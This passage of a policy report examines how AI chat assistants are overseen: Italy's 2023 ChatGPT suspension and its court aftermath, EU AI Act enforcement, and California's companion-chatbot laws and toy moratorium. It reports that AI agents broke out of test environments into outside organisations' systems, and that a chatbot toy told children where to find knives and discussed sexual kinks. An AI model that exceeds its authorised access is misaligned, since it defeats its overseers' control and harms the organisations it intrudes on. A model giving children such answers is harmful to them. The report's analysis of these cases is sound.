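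The Garante argued that the rule applied only to ongoing violations. The violations for which it had fined OpenAI ended before February 2024, so the Garante believed Italy could still punish them. The court disagreed for two main reasons. First, the board had written that the question arises "mainly" with continuing violations, which does not exclude completed ones. Second, if jurisdiction depended on whether a violation had ended, a judge would have to examine the substance of a case to determine who could decide it.

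The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, so it never ruled on any of the following:

- whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data;
- whether the GDPR applied to the company from the day of ChatGPT's launch;
- whether it should have reported the leak to the Garante;
- whether its privacy information and lack of age checks broke the law;
- whether the fine and the compulsory campaign were proportionate.

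OpenAI had challenged only the later penalties, so the 2023 suspension was not at issue. The court also noted that a national authority may take temporary measures in urgent cases even when another country's authority has the lead. Another emergency suspension is therefore possible in principle.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, disputes the ruling. It argues that Ireland's power comes from OpenAI's Irish office and may not extend to conduct that ended before the office existed. If so, nobody can punish OpenAI for what it did at launch. A dozen European authorities are separately investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, and its maker could defeat every pending case in the same way by opening an office just before the first fine.

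The European Data Protection Board had expected the opposite from its rule. It chose the final decision as the cut-off partly to reduce the risk that no authority would consider itself responsible. Events so far give the critics some support. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three new inquiries announced that year, including one into X's use of personal data to train AI, but none into OpenAI. Still, the Italian fine was before the court throughout 2025, so Ireland had a reason to wait.

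The Garante had not decided whether to appeal when it received the ruling in March 2026, because the court had yet to publish its reasons. According to PPC Land (2026), the reasons became public on 28 May. The case history in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal after the annulment.

### What the block did to programmers

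Two economists at Monash University in Australia, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, used the suspension as a natural experiment. They studied programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, because it publicly records each user's daily activity.

Both studies use a method called difference-in-differences. The researchers measure how much activity changed in Italy after the ban, subtract the change over the same days in countries without one, and attribute what remains to the ban. The method works only if, without the ban, Italian programmers would have followed the same trend as programmers in those countries.

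Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. They measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download and install. On a given day, about 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban reduced that likelihood by 1.2 percentage points. The same users' total activity on GitHub did not change significantly, and users without an affiliation showed no effect.

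The economists suspected that programmers had lost the time looking for ways to get around the block. On the first working day of the ban, searches in Italy about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale of popularity. Over the week, they averaged about 21 points above the expected level. Use of the less detectable entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9%.

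A year later the economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), and reached a different result. They added Spain to the comparison and followed over 36,000 users for four working days before the ban and four after. They recorded whether each user did any productive work on a given day, such as submitting or reviewing code. The ban made no significant difference to this measure for users as a whole.

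Less experienced users (those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later) were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. This gain shrank after those two days. Experienced users produced about as much as before but were less likely to close "issues", which are bug reports and other project tasks. Their daily likelihood of closing one fell by about 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2%, though the statistical evidence for that drop is weak.

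The two results differ mainly because the studies measured different things. A programmer can easily postpone a release for two days while continuing to write code, so releases can halve without much loss of work. The second study also covered over four times as many users, a longer period and an additional country. The findings partly agree about who lost, since the first study's fall in releases was clearest among people with older accounts. But the fall was also clear among people with few followers, who may be less skilled, and that is hard to reconcile with the second study's gains for beginners.

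The second study deserves more weight. Its main result for beginners' work held up after a correction for testing many outcomes at once, and no similar pattern appeared when the economists pretended that the ban had begun a week earlier or before Easter 2022. The reason for the result is less certain. Beginners may have lost time to code whose faults they could not recognise. In an experiment the paper cites, ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Kreitmeir and Raschky acknowledge that ChatGPT may instead have distracted beginners.

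The figures do not measure the full effect of losing AI assistance. GitHub Copilot, a coding tool that also used OpenAI's technology, remained available in Italy, as did rival assistants, and anyone with a VPN could still reach ChatGPT. The studies also cover only public projects over little more than a week, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. They are a poor guide to how much disruption a ban on today's much more capable assistants would cause. They do show that a short suspension in 2023 caused limited disruption among the programmers most likely to notice it, and that the headline figure of 50% overstates even that disruption.

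### What four weeks obtained

The suspension's main benefit to Italy was speed. OpenAI published its privacy information, created ways to object and introduced an age gate within 30 days of the order. The Garante's investigation took 19 months to produce a penalty, which OpenAI then got overturned in court. OpenAI had a strong reason to comply with the order quickly, because each day of non-compliance kept it out of a national market, whereas it could contest a fine while continuing to operate.

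Other countries show what might have happened without a suspension. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states investigated ChatGPT in 2023 while people kept using it. By March 2026, none had published a final decision on the launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Canadian regulators opened an investigation in spring 2023 and concluded three years later, in May 2026, that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset, PPC Land reports. These countries may have had less reason to hurry because OpenAI had already made changes for Italy, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of suspending.

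The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the European investigations with helping to push OpenAI into establishing a European presence, which it says OpenAI would not have done voluntarily. This is doubtful, because OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary before the Italian order. The evidence that the order led to the specific changes of April 2023 is much stronger, because OpenAI reported them to the Garante condition by condition.

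A suspension leads a company to improve its product only if the company wants to return to the market. The Garante has also banned DeepSeek, whose maker did not engage with the GDPR's requirements, and that ban was still in force in March 2026. The ban protects Italians' data to the extent that Italians comply with it, but it has not improved the product.

Ireland's privacy regulator obtained changes from Meta without making it withdraw a product. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on the public posts of adults in Europe. During the pause, which lasted nearly a year, the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board how privacy law applied to AI models and received an opinion in December. Meta added clearer notices, better ways to object and technical measures to remove identifying details before it began training in May 2025. The pause addressed a defined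 legal question that a specific body was responsible for answering. The Irish regulator also intervened before training began, whereas Italy acted four months after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI had already used the data.

The Garante did not design its suspension as a study. It did not measure how many children were using ChatGPT, what answers they received or how often the assistant made false claims about real people, so it could not tell whether the new age gate or the correction form reduced any harm. Four weeks would have been too short to observe most effects on society, and the others would have been harder to measure because people could easily get around the block. The research on programmers was possible only because GitHub happened to keep public records.

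Of the original concerns, the lack of information came closest to being resolved. The demand about children's access was weakened and then became a plan for age checks. People continued to complain about false statements, including in a case that the privacy group noyb brought in Austria in April 2024. No Italian court has settled the dispute over training data, and the EU's later rules for general-purpose AI models addressed it differently, without suspending anything.

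## The EU AI Act as oversight without a halt

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, more than a year after Italy let ChatGPT return. Under the Act, a company can put a chat assistant on the market without permission. While it is on sale, the company must meet certain duties, and officials can question the company, test its models and fine it. They can also take a model off the market, though they intend to try milder measures first.

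### What the maker of a chat assistant must do

The Act treats the product and the model inside it separately. For the product, the main duty is disclosure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Their makers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as AI-generated.

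The Commission, the EU's executive body, expects these rules to reduce deception. They will do less about emotional dependence, since many people who grow attached to a companion chatbot already know it is a machine. The Act's older ban on systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways is more relevant to that problem.

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include every model behind a major chat assistant. Developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, which Italy's regulator had to request from OpenAI.

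Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from a model's advanced capabilities. The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model itself, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the developers of these models must:

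- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and attack.

The threshold gives officials the clear line that the 2023 open letter lacked. But it measures the computation used in training, not how many people use the product or how vulnerable they are. A companion chatbot with millions of teenage users could run on a smaller model and be exempt from all four duties.

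Such a product may also have a different supervisor. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models and any assistant whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT or Claude. A companion app built on another company's model normally falls to a national authority, and many countries were slow to set theirs up. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact, although the deadline had been August 2025.

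The duties and powers arrived in stages, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Gao, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describe:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on harmful practices such as manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over those models; chatbot disclosure; marking of output from new systems |
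| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output from systems already on the market in August; bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

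For a year, then, developers had duties that nobody could enforce. The limited evidence on how they behaved is not encouraging. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions of their training data, while open-source providers such as Hugging Face had already published detailed ones.

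### From a question to a recall

The European Commission normally begins enforcement by holding technical talks with developers, which it describes as "a first tool of choice". It expected to hold more of these talks after August 2026. It reserves its formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough.

The mildest of those powers is to request documents or information. Article 91, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires each request to state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

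The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the source code and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The Commission sets the terms of this access, whereas some AI companies have admitted outside evaluators voluntarily on terms they negotiated.

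If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. If the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission may make them binding and close the case. Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can back all of these requests with fines. Under Article 101, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €30 billion could face a fine of €900 million, sixty times what Italy tried to collect from OpenAI. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, withholding or falsifying information, refusing access for an evaluation, or ignoring a requested measure. Under Article 93, a recall is a request, so a developer that refused to withdraw its model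 would initially risk a fine.

A halt is therefore usually the last step, but the law does not require that order. Article 93 lets the Commission request a withdrawal where this is "necessary and appropriate", without holding talks first. Under the implementing regulation, in urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the available evidence points to a violation. This is close to the emergency power that Italy's regulator used in 2023, and it partly addresses the worry that oversight always arrives too late.

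The Act also avoids the change of jurisdiction that sank the Italian fine, because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU.

The halts named in the Act apply to offering a model on the market, and none expressly stops a developer from training a more capable one. They also work best on models that run on the developer's own computers. If a company has let the public download a model's weights, it can stop offering them but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

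### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office faced its first test before its powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment. The models were working as agents, using software tools to carry out a task rather than just answering questions. A recent Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

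Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. His complaint points to a weakness, since the duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year, though it is less clear whether that duty covered this incident.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* says the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said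 the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some.

In September the Commission began to talk openly about the strongest remedy, which is to restrict, withdraw or recall models. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it could do so "in extreme cases and where necessary", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). He also said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control.

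Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said the office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

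Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exemption made sense when the main danger was a faulty product reaching customers, but it fits badly when a model can do damage during a test. If the lawyers who favour a narrow reading are right, the EU can recall a model that misbehaves after release but may have little power over it before then.

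As far as is publicly known, the AI Office had gone no further than requesting information by early December 2026. No fines, withdrawals or recalls under its new powers had become public, nor had any changes to chat assistants resulting from the requests. Italy's suspension brought visible changes within a month, but they were easy to check, such as a new form. The AI Office has to judge whether a company can keep its models under control, which takes longer and requires technical staff.

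Staffing may be the tightest limit on oversight. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models, while Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 work on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them, but it first met only around the time enforcement began.

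The requests are also mainly about dangerous capabilities and security. A different EU law may matter more for the effects of assistants on ordinary users. On 31 August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, which BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) calls a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. Services in this tier must assess their risks to minors and to users' mental well-being every year and pay for independent audits. This comes close to the study of social effects that supporters of a pause wanted, but it happens while people use the product. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), so the results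 can't be judged yet.

### Stopping the clock on the rules

On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, published an open letter asking the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted to delay the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and argued that unclear and overlapping rules were holding European companies back. The Commission replied the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period.

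In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which apply to AI used for sensitive decisions in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. A general chat assistant is not usually high-risk, but an employer that uses one to sift job applications may bring it under these rules. The proposal, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, was part of a wider effort to simplify EU law. The Commission said it wanted a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly implementation". Its main practical argument was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and that many member states were late in designating their national authorities.

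The companies had a point about lateness. Even for the chatbot disclosure rule, which took effect on time, the Commission published its guidelines only 13 days in advance, on 20 July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026).

Critics replied that the EU was giving way to industry. More than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions had called the wider package, which also proposed changes to privacy law, the largest rollback of digital rights in EU history. The harm from delay is also easy to overlook, because the companies that save money are identifiable, while most job applicants rejected by a faulty system never find out.

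Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. This version delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and those for AI inside regulated products by 12. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once the standards were ready, or when these delays ended at the latest. Lawmakers fixed the start dates instead, so the delay cannot end early, and late standards cannot extend it without another change in the law.

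Chat assistants gained very little time. Makers of existing systems got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Commission had proposed six months. The duties for general-purpose models and the powers to enforce them stayed on schedule, although the companies had asked for a delay there too. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended law, therefore calls it misleading to say that the Act "was delayed", noting that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans.

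Some of the changes did strengthen supervision. The European Commission's list of changes includes putting the AI Office in charge of assistants built by the developer of the underlying model, so the office doesn't have to coordinate with 27 countries. But the list also includes changes that permanently reduce oversight. Companies no longer have to follow a standard plan for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, and they face fewer registration requirements. These changes are harder to defend as a response to late standards, because they will still apply when the standards are ready.

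The Omnibus clearly weakened the requirements for high-risk uses, which it reduced as well as delayed, but it hardly weakened those for chat assistants. The greater risk to oversight of chat assistants is that the AI Office has strong legal powers but only about 40 people to use them, while companies improve their models within months.

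## California's pause on chatbot toys and its rules for companion chatbots

On 10 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that lets companies keep offering companion chatbots to children if they meet a long list of duties, and another that bans the sale of toys containing such chatbots until 2031. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Newsom signed 13 child-safety bills that day, including one that restricts features such as infinite scroll for under-16s. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, was an author of both chatbot laws, and nobody in the state Senate voted against either. The same lawmakers chose oversight for one product and a pause for the other, so the difference has little to do with who was in power.

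### The first companion chatbot law

California already had a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Enacts Landmark Age Verification, Social Media Warning, and AI Chatbot Safety*. The law covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, video-game characters that discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

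General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT can qualify too. Many of them use emotional language and remember earlier chats, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026) points out.

SB 243 requires operators, the companies that offer these chatbots, to:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if they could reasonably think otherwise;
- follow a published procedure for preventing answers that encourage suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service;
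- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine;
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct;
- report every year, from July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

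The protections for minors were weak. Most applied only if the operator knew that a user was under 18. The committee also cites an estimate that the average user of Character.AI, a popular companion app, spends about two hours a day on it, so a typical user might never see a reminder that appears every three hours.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

Lawmakers had also passed a stricter bill in 2025. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably do certain harmful things. These included encouraging self-harm or violence and having sexually explicit conversations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

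Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he warned that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products entirely, and he argued that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely.

His reading of the bill was plausible. A language model can give so many different answers that its developer can rarely rule out a harmful one, so a cautious company might have excluded everyone under 18. Supporters of the bill could reply that a company unable to rule out such answers should not offer the product to children. Supporters of the 2023 open letter had made a similar demand of AI developers.

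After vetoing AB 1064, Newsom promised to work on a new bill the following year, and Contra Costa News' *Governor Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation* (2025) quotes supporters of AB 1064 who planned to bring it back. Common Sense Media, the child-advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, instead joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child-safety groups criticised the measure's content and the decision to bypass the Legislature, and the partners dropped it. Lawmakers then used the measure's framework as a starting point for a new bill, SB 1119. Concern continued after the veto, but the main demand had shifted from keeping unsafe chatbots away from minors to regulating minors' use of them.

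### Adam's Law

SB 1119 is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family blames OpenAI, which denies responsibility. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

The final text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes alongside earlier drafts, goes well beyond SB 243:

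| | SB 243 (2025) | Adam's Law (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets child protections | Users the operator knows are minors | Users whose age data show they are under 18, or all users if the operator prefers |
| Time limits | None, only a reminder every three hours | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this |
| Sex and romance | Steps against explicit images and urging minors to engage in sexual conduct | Also steps against expressing romantic interest in a child |
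| Emotional dependence | A reminder that the chatbot is not human | Steps against excessive praise, claims to have feelings and encouraging a child to rely on it for support; memory of past chats off by default |
| Danger of suicide | Referral to a crisis service | Also a notice to a parent or direct access to a helpline, if the threat is credible and imminent |
| Outside checks | Annual reports to the state | Also independent audits every two years |

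Operators must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the final wording lets the operator either alert parents or give the child direct access to a helpline, although Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents. The operator must try to inform a parent once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

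Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. The law also deletes SB 243's protections for known minors, but it does not delay that deletion. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass, so children may have less protection in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before they passed it. They removed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk to minors. The June draft had also required annual audits, a yearly public report on them by the state's Attorney General, and a way for qualified researchers to study anonymised audit data. The final law requires the first audits by January 2029, or before release for later products. The law's official summary doesn't mention the public report or researchers' access. The Attorney General receives a summary of each audit and can demand the full report for cause, but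 it stays confidential.

These changes make it harder for the public to learn from children's use of the product. Parents and researchers may hear little of what the auditors learn about how chatbots affect children.

OpenAI supported the law because it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June draft unless lawmakers made it less prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network argued that it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. A large company like OpenAI can spread the cost of an audit over far more users, so its support doesn't refute that complaint.

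### Four years without chatbot toys

SB 867, the toy law, bans anyone from making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, or offering one to a retailer. Lawmakers describe it as a four-year moratorium, and it ends automatically on 1 January 2031. Belsky (2026) reported in *When a toy becomes a friend* that the ban had not yet begun in early December 2026.

The bill's age limit changed twice. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) shows that Padilla's first version, from January 2026, covered toys for children aged 12 or under. An amendment in February raised the limit to under 18. On 27 August, four days before the final votes, the Assembly lowered it to under 16.

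The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 in May. The Assembly passed it 74 to 1 on 31 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the same day, again without opposition. Only two organisations had registered objections. The Civil Justice Association of California thought the definition of a toy was too vague and would invite lawsuits. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, but the final law includes no such condition.

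Senator Steve Padilla wanted the pause to give the state time to write safety rules. In *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*, published by his office, he spoke of putting "the time and thought necessary" into a framework that would protect children. But SB 867 does not require anyone to write that framework. It orders no study, names no agency or expert panel, and provides no money.

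The only expected spending in the legislative analyses is on enforcement. The state's Department of Justice expects to need up to $850,000 a year for a lawyer, an investigator, a technical specialist and a secretary, and lawmakers would still have to approve the funds. The courts may also face extra costs, which nobody has estimated. By comparison, when the US government paused gain-of-function research in 2014, it at least gave a federal board the job of recommending rules.

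The ban ends on a fixed date, so the toys can return in 2031 whether or not California has written rules for them. Adam's Law would probably apply to them by then, since a chatbot inside a toy bear can meet the same definition as one on a phone. Its limits on time, memory and romance would suit a toy well, but someone would still have to decide what counts as excessive praise for a three-year-old and how to explain to a child that young that the bear is a machine.

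Manufacturers may also be able to avoid the ban. To count as a companion chatbot, a product must be able to sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions". A manufacturer could sell a toy bear with no memory of earlier conversations and argue that the law does not cover it, although the bear could still give a child dangerous advice.

### What the toy tests found

Most of the direct evidence for the pause comes from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. For its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the group tested four chatbot toys already on sale. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, three of them used some version of ChatGPT, even though OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use its models. Companies were marketing many such toys for children as young as three.

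The researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects and mature topics. Kumma, a FoloToy teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, performed worst on dangerous objects. It reliably told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. It also explained how to light a match, while adding that matches were for grown-ups. When a researcher mentioned sexual kinks, the bear described several and asked which would be the most fun to explore.

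Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, notes in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026) that Kumma's safeguards held at first but broke down as the conversation went on. The committee describes this as a known weakness of chatbots. It is a particular problem in a toy, because a parent who tries the bear for five minutes may miss failures that appear when a child talks to it all afternoon. The one-hour limit in Adam's Law might help with this on other devices, but only if their safeguards last an hour.

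The tests show that at least one company sold a children's toy without making it safe, but not how often children encounter such answers. In the published transcripts, researchers deliberately raised the subject of sex, which a small child is less likely to do, and four toys are a small sample.

Supporters of the ban also relied heavily on cases that didn't involve toys. Padilla's office opens its fact sheet on the bill, *SB 867 – Moratorium on AI-Powered Toys*, with the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after becoming intensely attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company. California left apps of that kind on the market and banned toys, although there was much less evidence that toys caused serious harm. The amount of known harm cannot explain why the state treated toys more strictly, but the children's age is a fair reason to act on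 less evidence.

FoloToy withdrew its Kumma bear after PIRG published its findings, and ran a safety audit. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules. Hinduja says that when the bear went back on sale, it no longer explained how to start a fire or took part in sexual conversations. He concludes that public testing fixed the problem within weeks and that a ban was unnecessary.

The Kumma case is a good example of oversight working, but it included a short halt. Kumma was off the market while FoloToy repaired it, and OpenAI's suspension gave the company another reason to act. That halt affected one faulty product and ended with specific changes, whereas SB 867 applies to every chatbot toy and ends on a set date. The repair also depended on an outside group finding the faults after the bear had gone on sale. There might still be other faults that nobody has tested for.

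### Studying toys without selling them

Hinduja published his objections five days before the final votes. He argued that researchers know very little about AI toys and that a four-year sales ban would help keep them from learning much more by 2031. A laboratory study can show how a child reacts to a toy over a few hours, but researchers need the toys to be in homes to learn how a year of ordinary use affects a developing child.

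Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, wants safety standards in place before the toys reach children. In its fact sheet, Padilla's office accuses technology companies of using children as "guinea pigs" to test their products. It adds that one flaw in a toy's software could affect millions of children at once, and that an update can change how a toy behaves after a parent has bought it.

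Researchers could still learn a good deal during the ban:

- Adults can test what a toy says, as PIRG did, without involving a child. They could also write programs that imitate a child and hold thousands of long conversations with the underlying model.
- Small supervised studies can show how children respond. University of Cambridge researchers watched 14 young children play with a leading AI toy. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, replied that it was a happy little bot and asked what to talk about next.
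- Families can keep using toys they already own, because SB 867 bans making and selling them but not playing with them. Researchers could follow those children for years.
- Researchers can compare children in California with children in places where the toys remain on sale, much as two economists used Italy's ChatGPT suspension to study programmers.

Only the last two could reveal long-term effects, and both work best if data collection starts before the ban. Researchers could also run a careful trial, lending toys to families who agree to take part, monitoring the conversations and stopping if something goes wrong. This would resemble the staged drug trials that Marcus and Rempel Garner proposed as a model for chatbots in 2023. SB 867 makes such a trial harder than necessary because it bans manufacturing and exchanging these toys as well as selling them, and has no exemption for research.

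Hinduja therefore overstates his case when he says that a ban removes the conditions for gathering evidence. Chatbot toys were on sale when he wrote, and by his own account researchers had learned very little from that. Sales provide users to study, but somebody still has to organise and pay for the research. His prediction for 2031 could still come true, mainly because California has not asked anyone to do that research. The value of a delay depends on how quickly people learn during it, and SB 867 does nothing to speed up the learning.

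The Cambridge researchers called for enforceable standards, tests with children before release, and labels that show parents what a toy records and the ages for which its maker has tested it. They did not recommend a ban.

Their recommendations support another of Hinduja's objections, that SB 867 treats careful and careless companies alike. He imagines one toy that gives parents a transcript of every conversation, deletes it after 90 days and has working parental controls, and another that does none of this. The law bans both, so a company gains nothing in California by making the safer one. Lawmakers could have avoided this by allowing a toy back on sale once it met a published standard, though someone would first have had to write that standard.

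Hinduja also complained that the bill ignored the chatbots that children use most. In a national survey that he and Justin Patchin published in spring 2026, three in five American teenagers said they had used a conversational chatbot. Nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience, such as manipulation or encouragement to self-harm. His objection would be strong if California had passed only SB 867, but it is weaker because Adam's Law deals with many of those chatbots.

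### Why the toy ban succeeded

In his general statement on the September laws, Newsom said that protections must keep pace as innovation speeds up (MLex, *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). That would have been an equally good reason to sign AB 1064, which he rejected, so it does not explain why he later accepted a ban on chatbot toys.

The most likely explanation is that far fewer people depended on the toys. AB 1064 might have cut teenagers off from general assistants they were already using, including for schoolwork. SB 867 does not affect those assistants. Newsom's argument that adolescents must learn to use AI also has little relevance to a three-year-old with a chatbot toy. Finally, the toy ban expires, whereas AB 1064 would have set a lasting condition for offering chatbots to minors.

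SB 867 also faced weaker opposition. Technology trade groups campaigned for changes to Adam's Law, but none appears on the legislative list of opponents to SB 867. Opposition might have grown if the state had waited. Mattel, one of the world's largest toymakers, announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, and a popular line of AI toys would have given more companies and parents a reason to resist a ban.

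California's actions fit Collingridge's dilemma. The state stopped the toys early, when stopping them was easy but little was known about their effects. By the time it regulated companion chatbots, it had more evidence of harm, but millions of people were already using them. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Padilla's office, similarly presents the pause as a chance to update the rules before a new class of products reaches children.

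### Character.AI's own ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI went further than California's law required. On 29 October 2025, about two weeks after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the company announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit over time.

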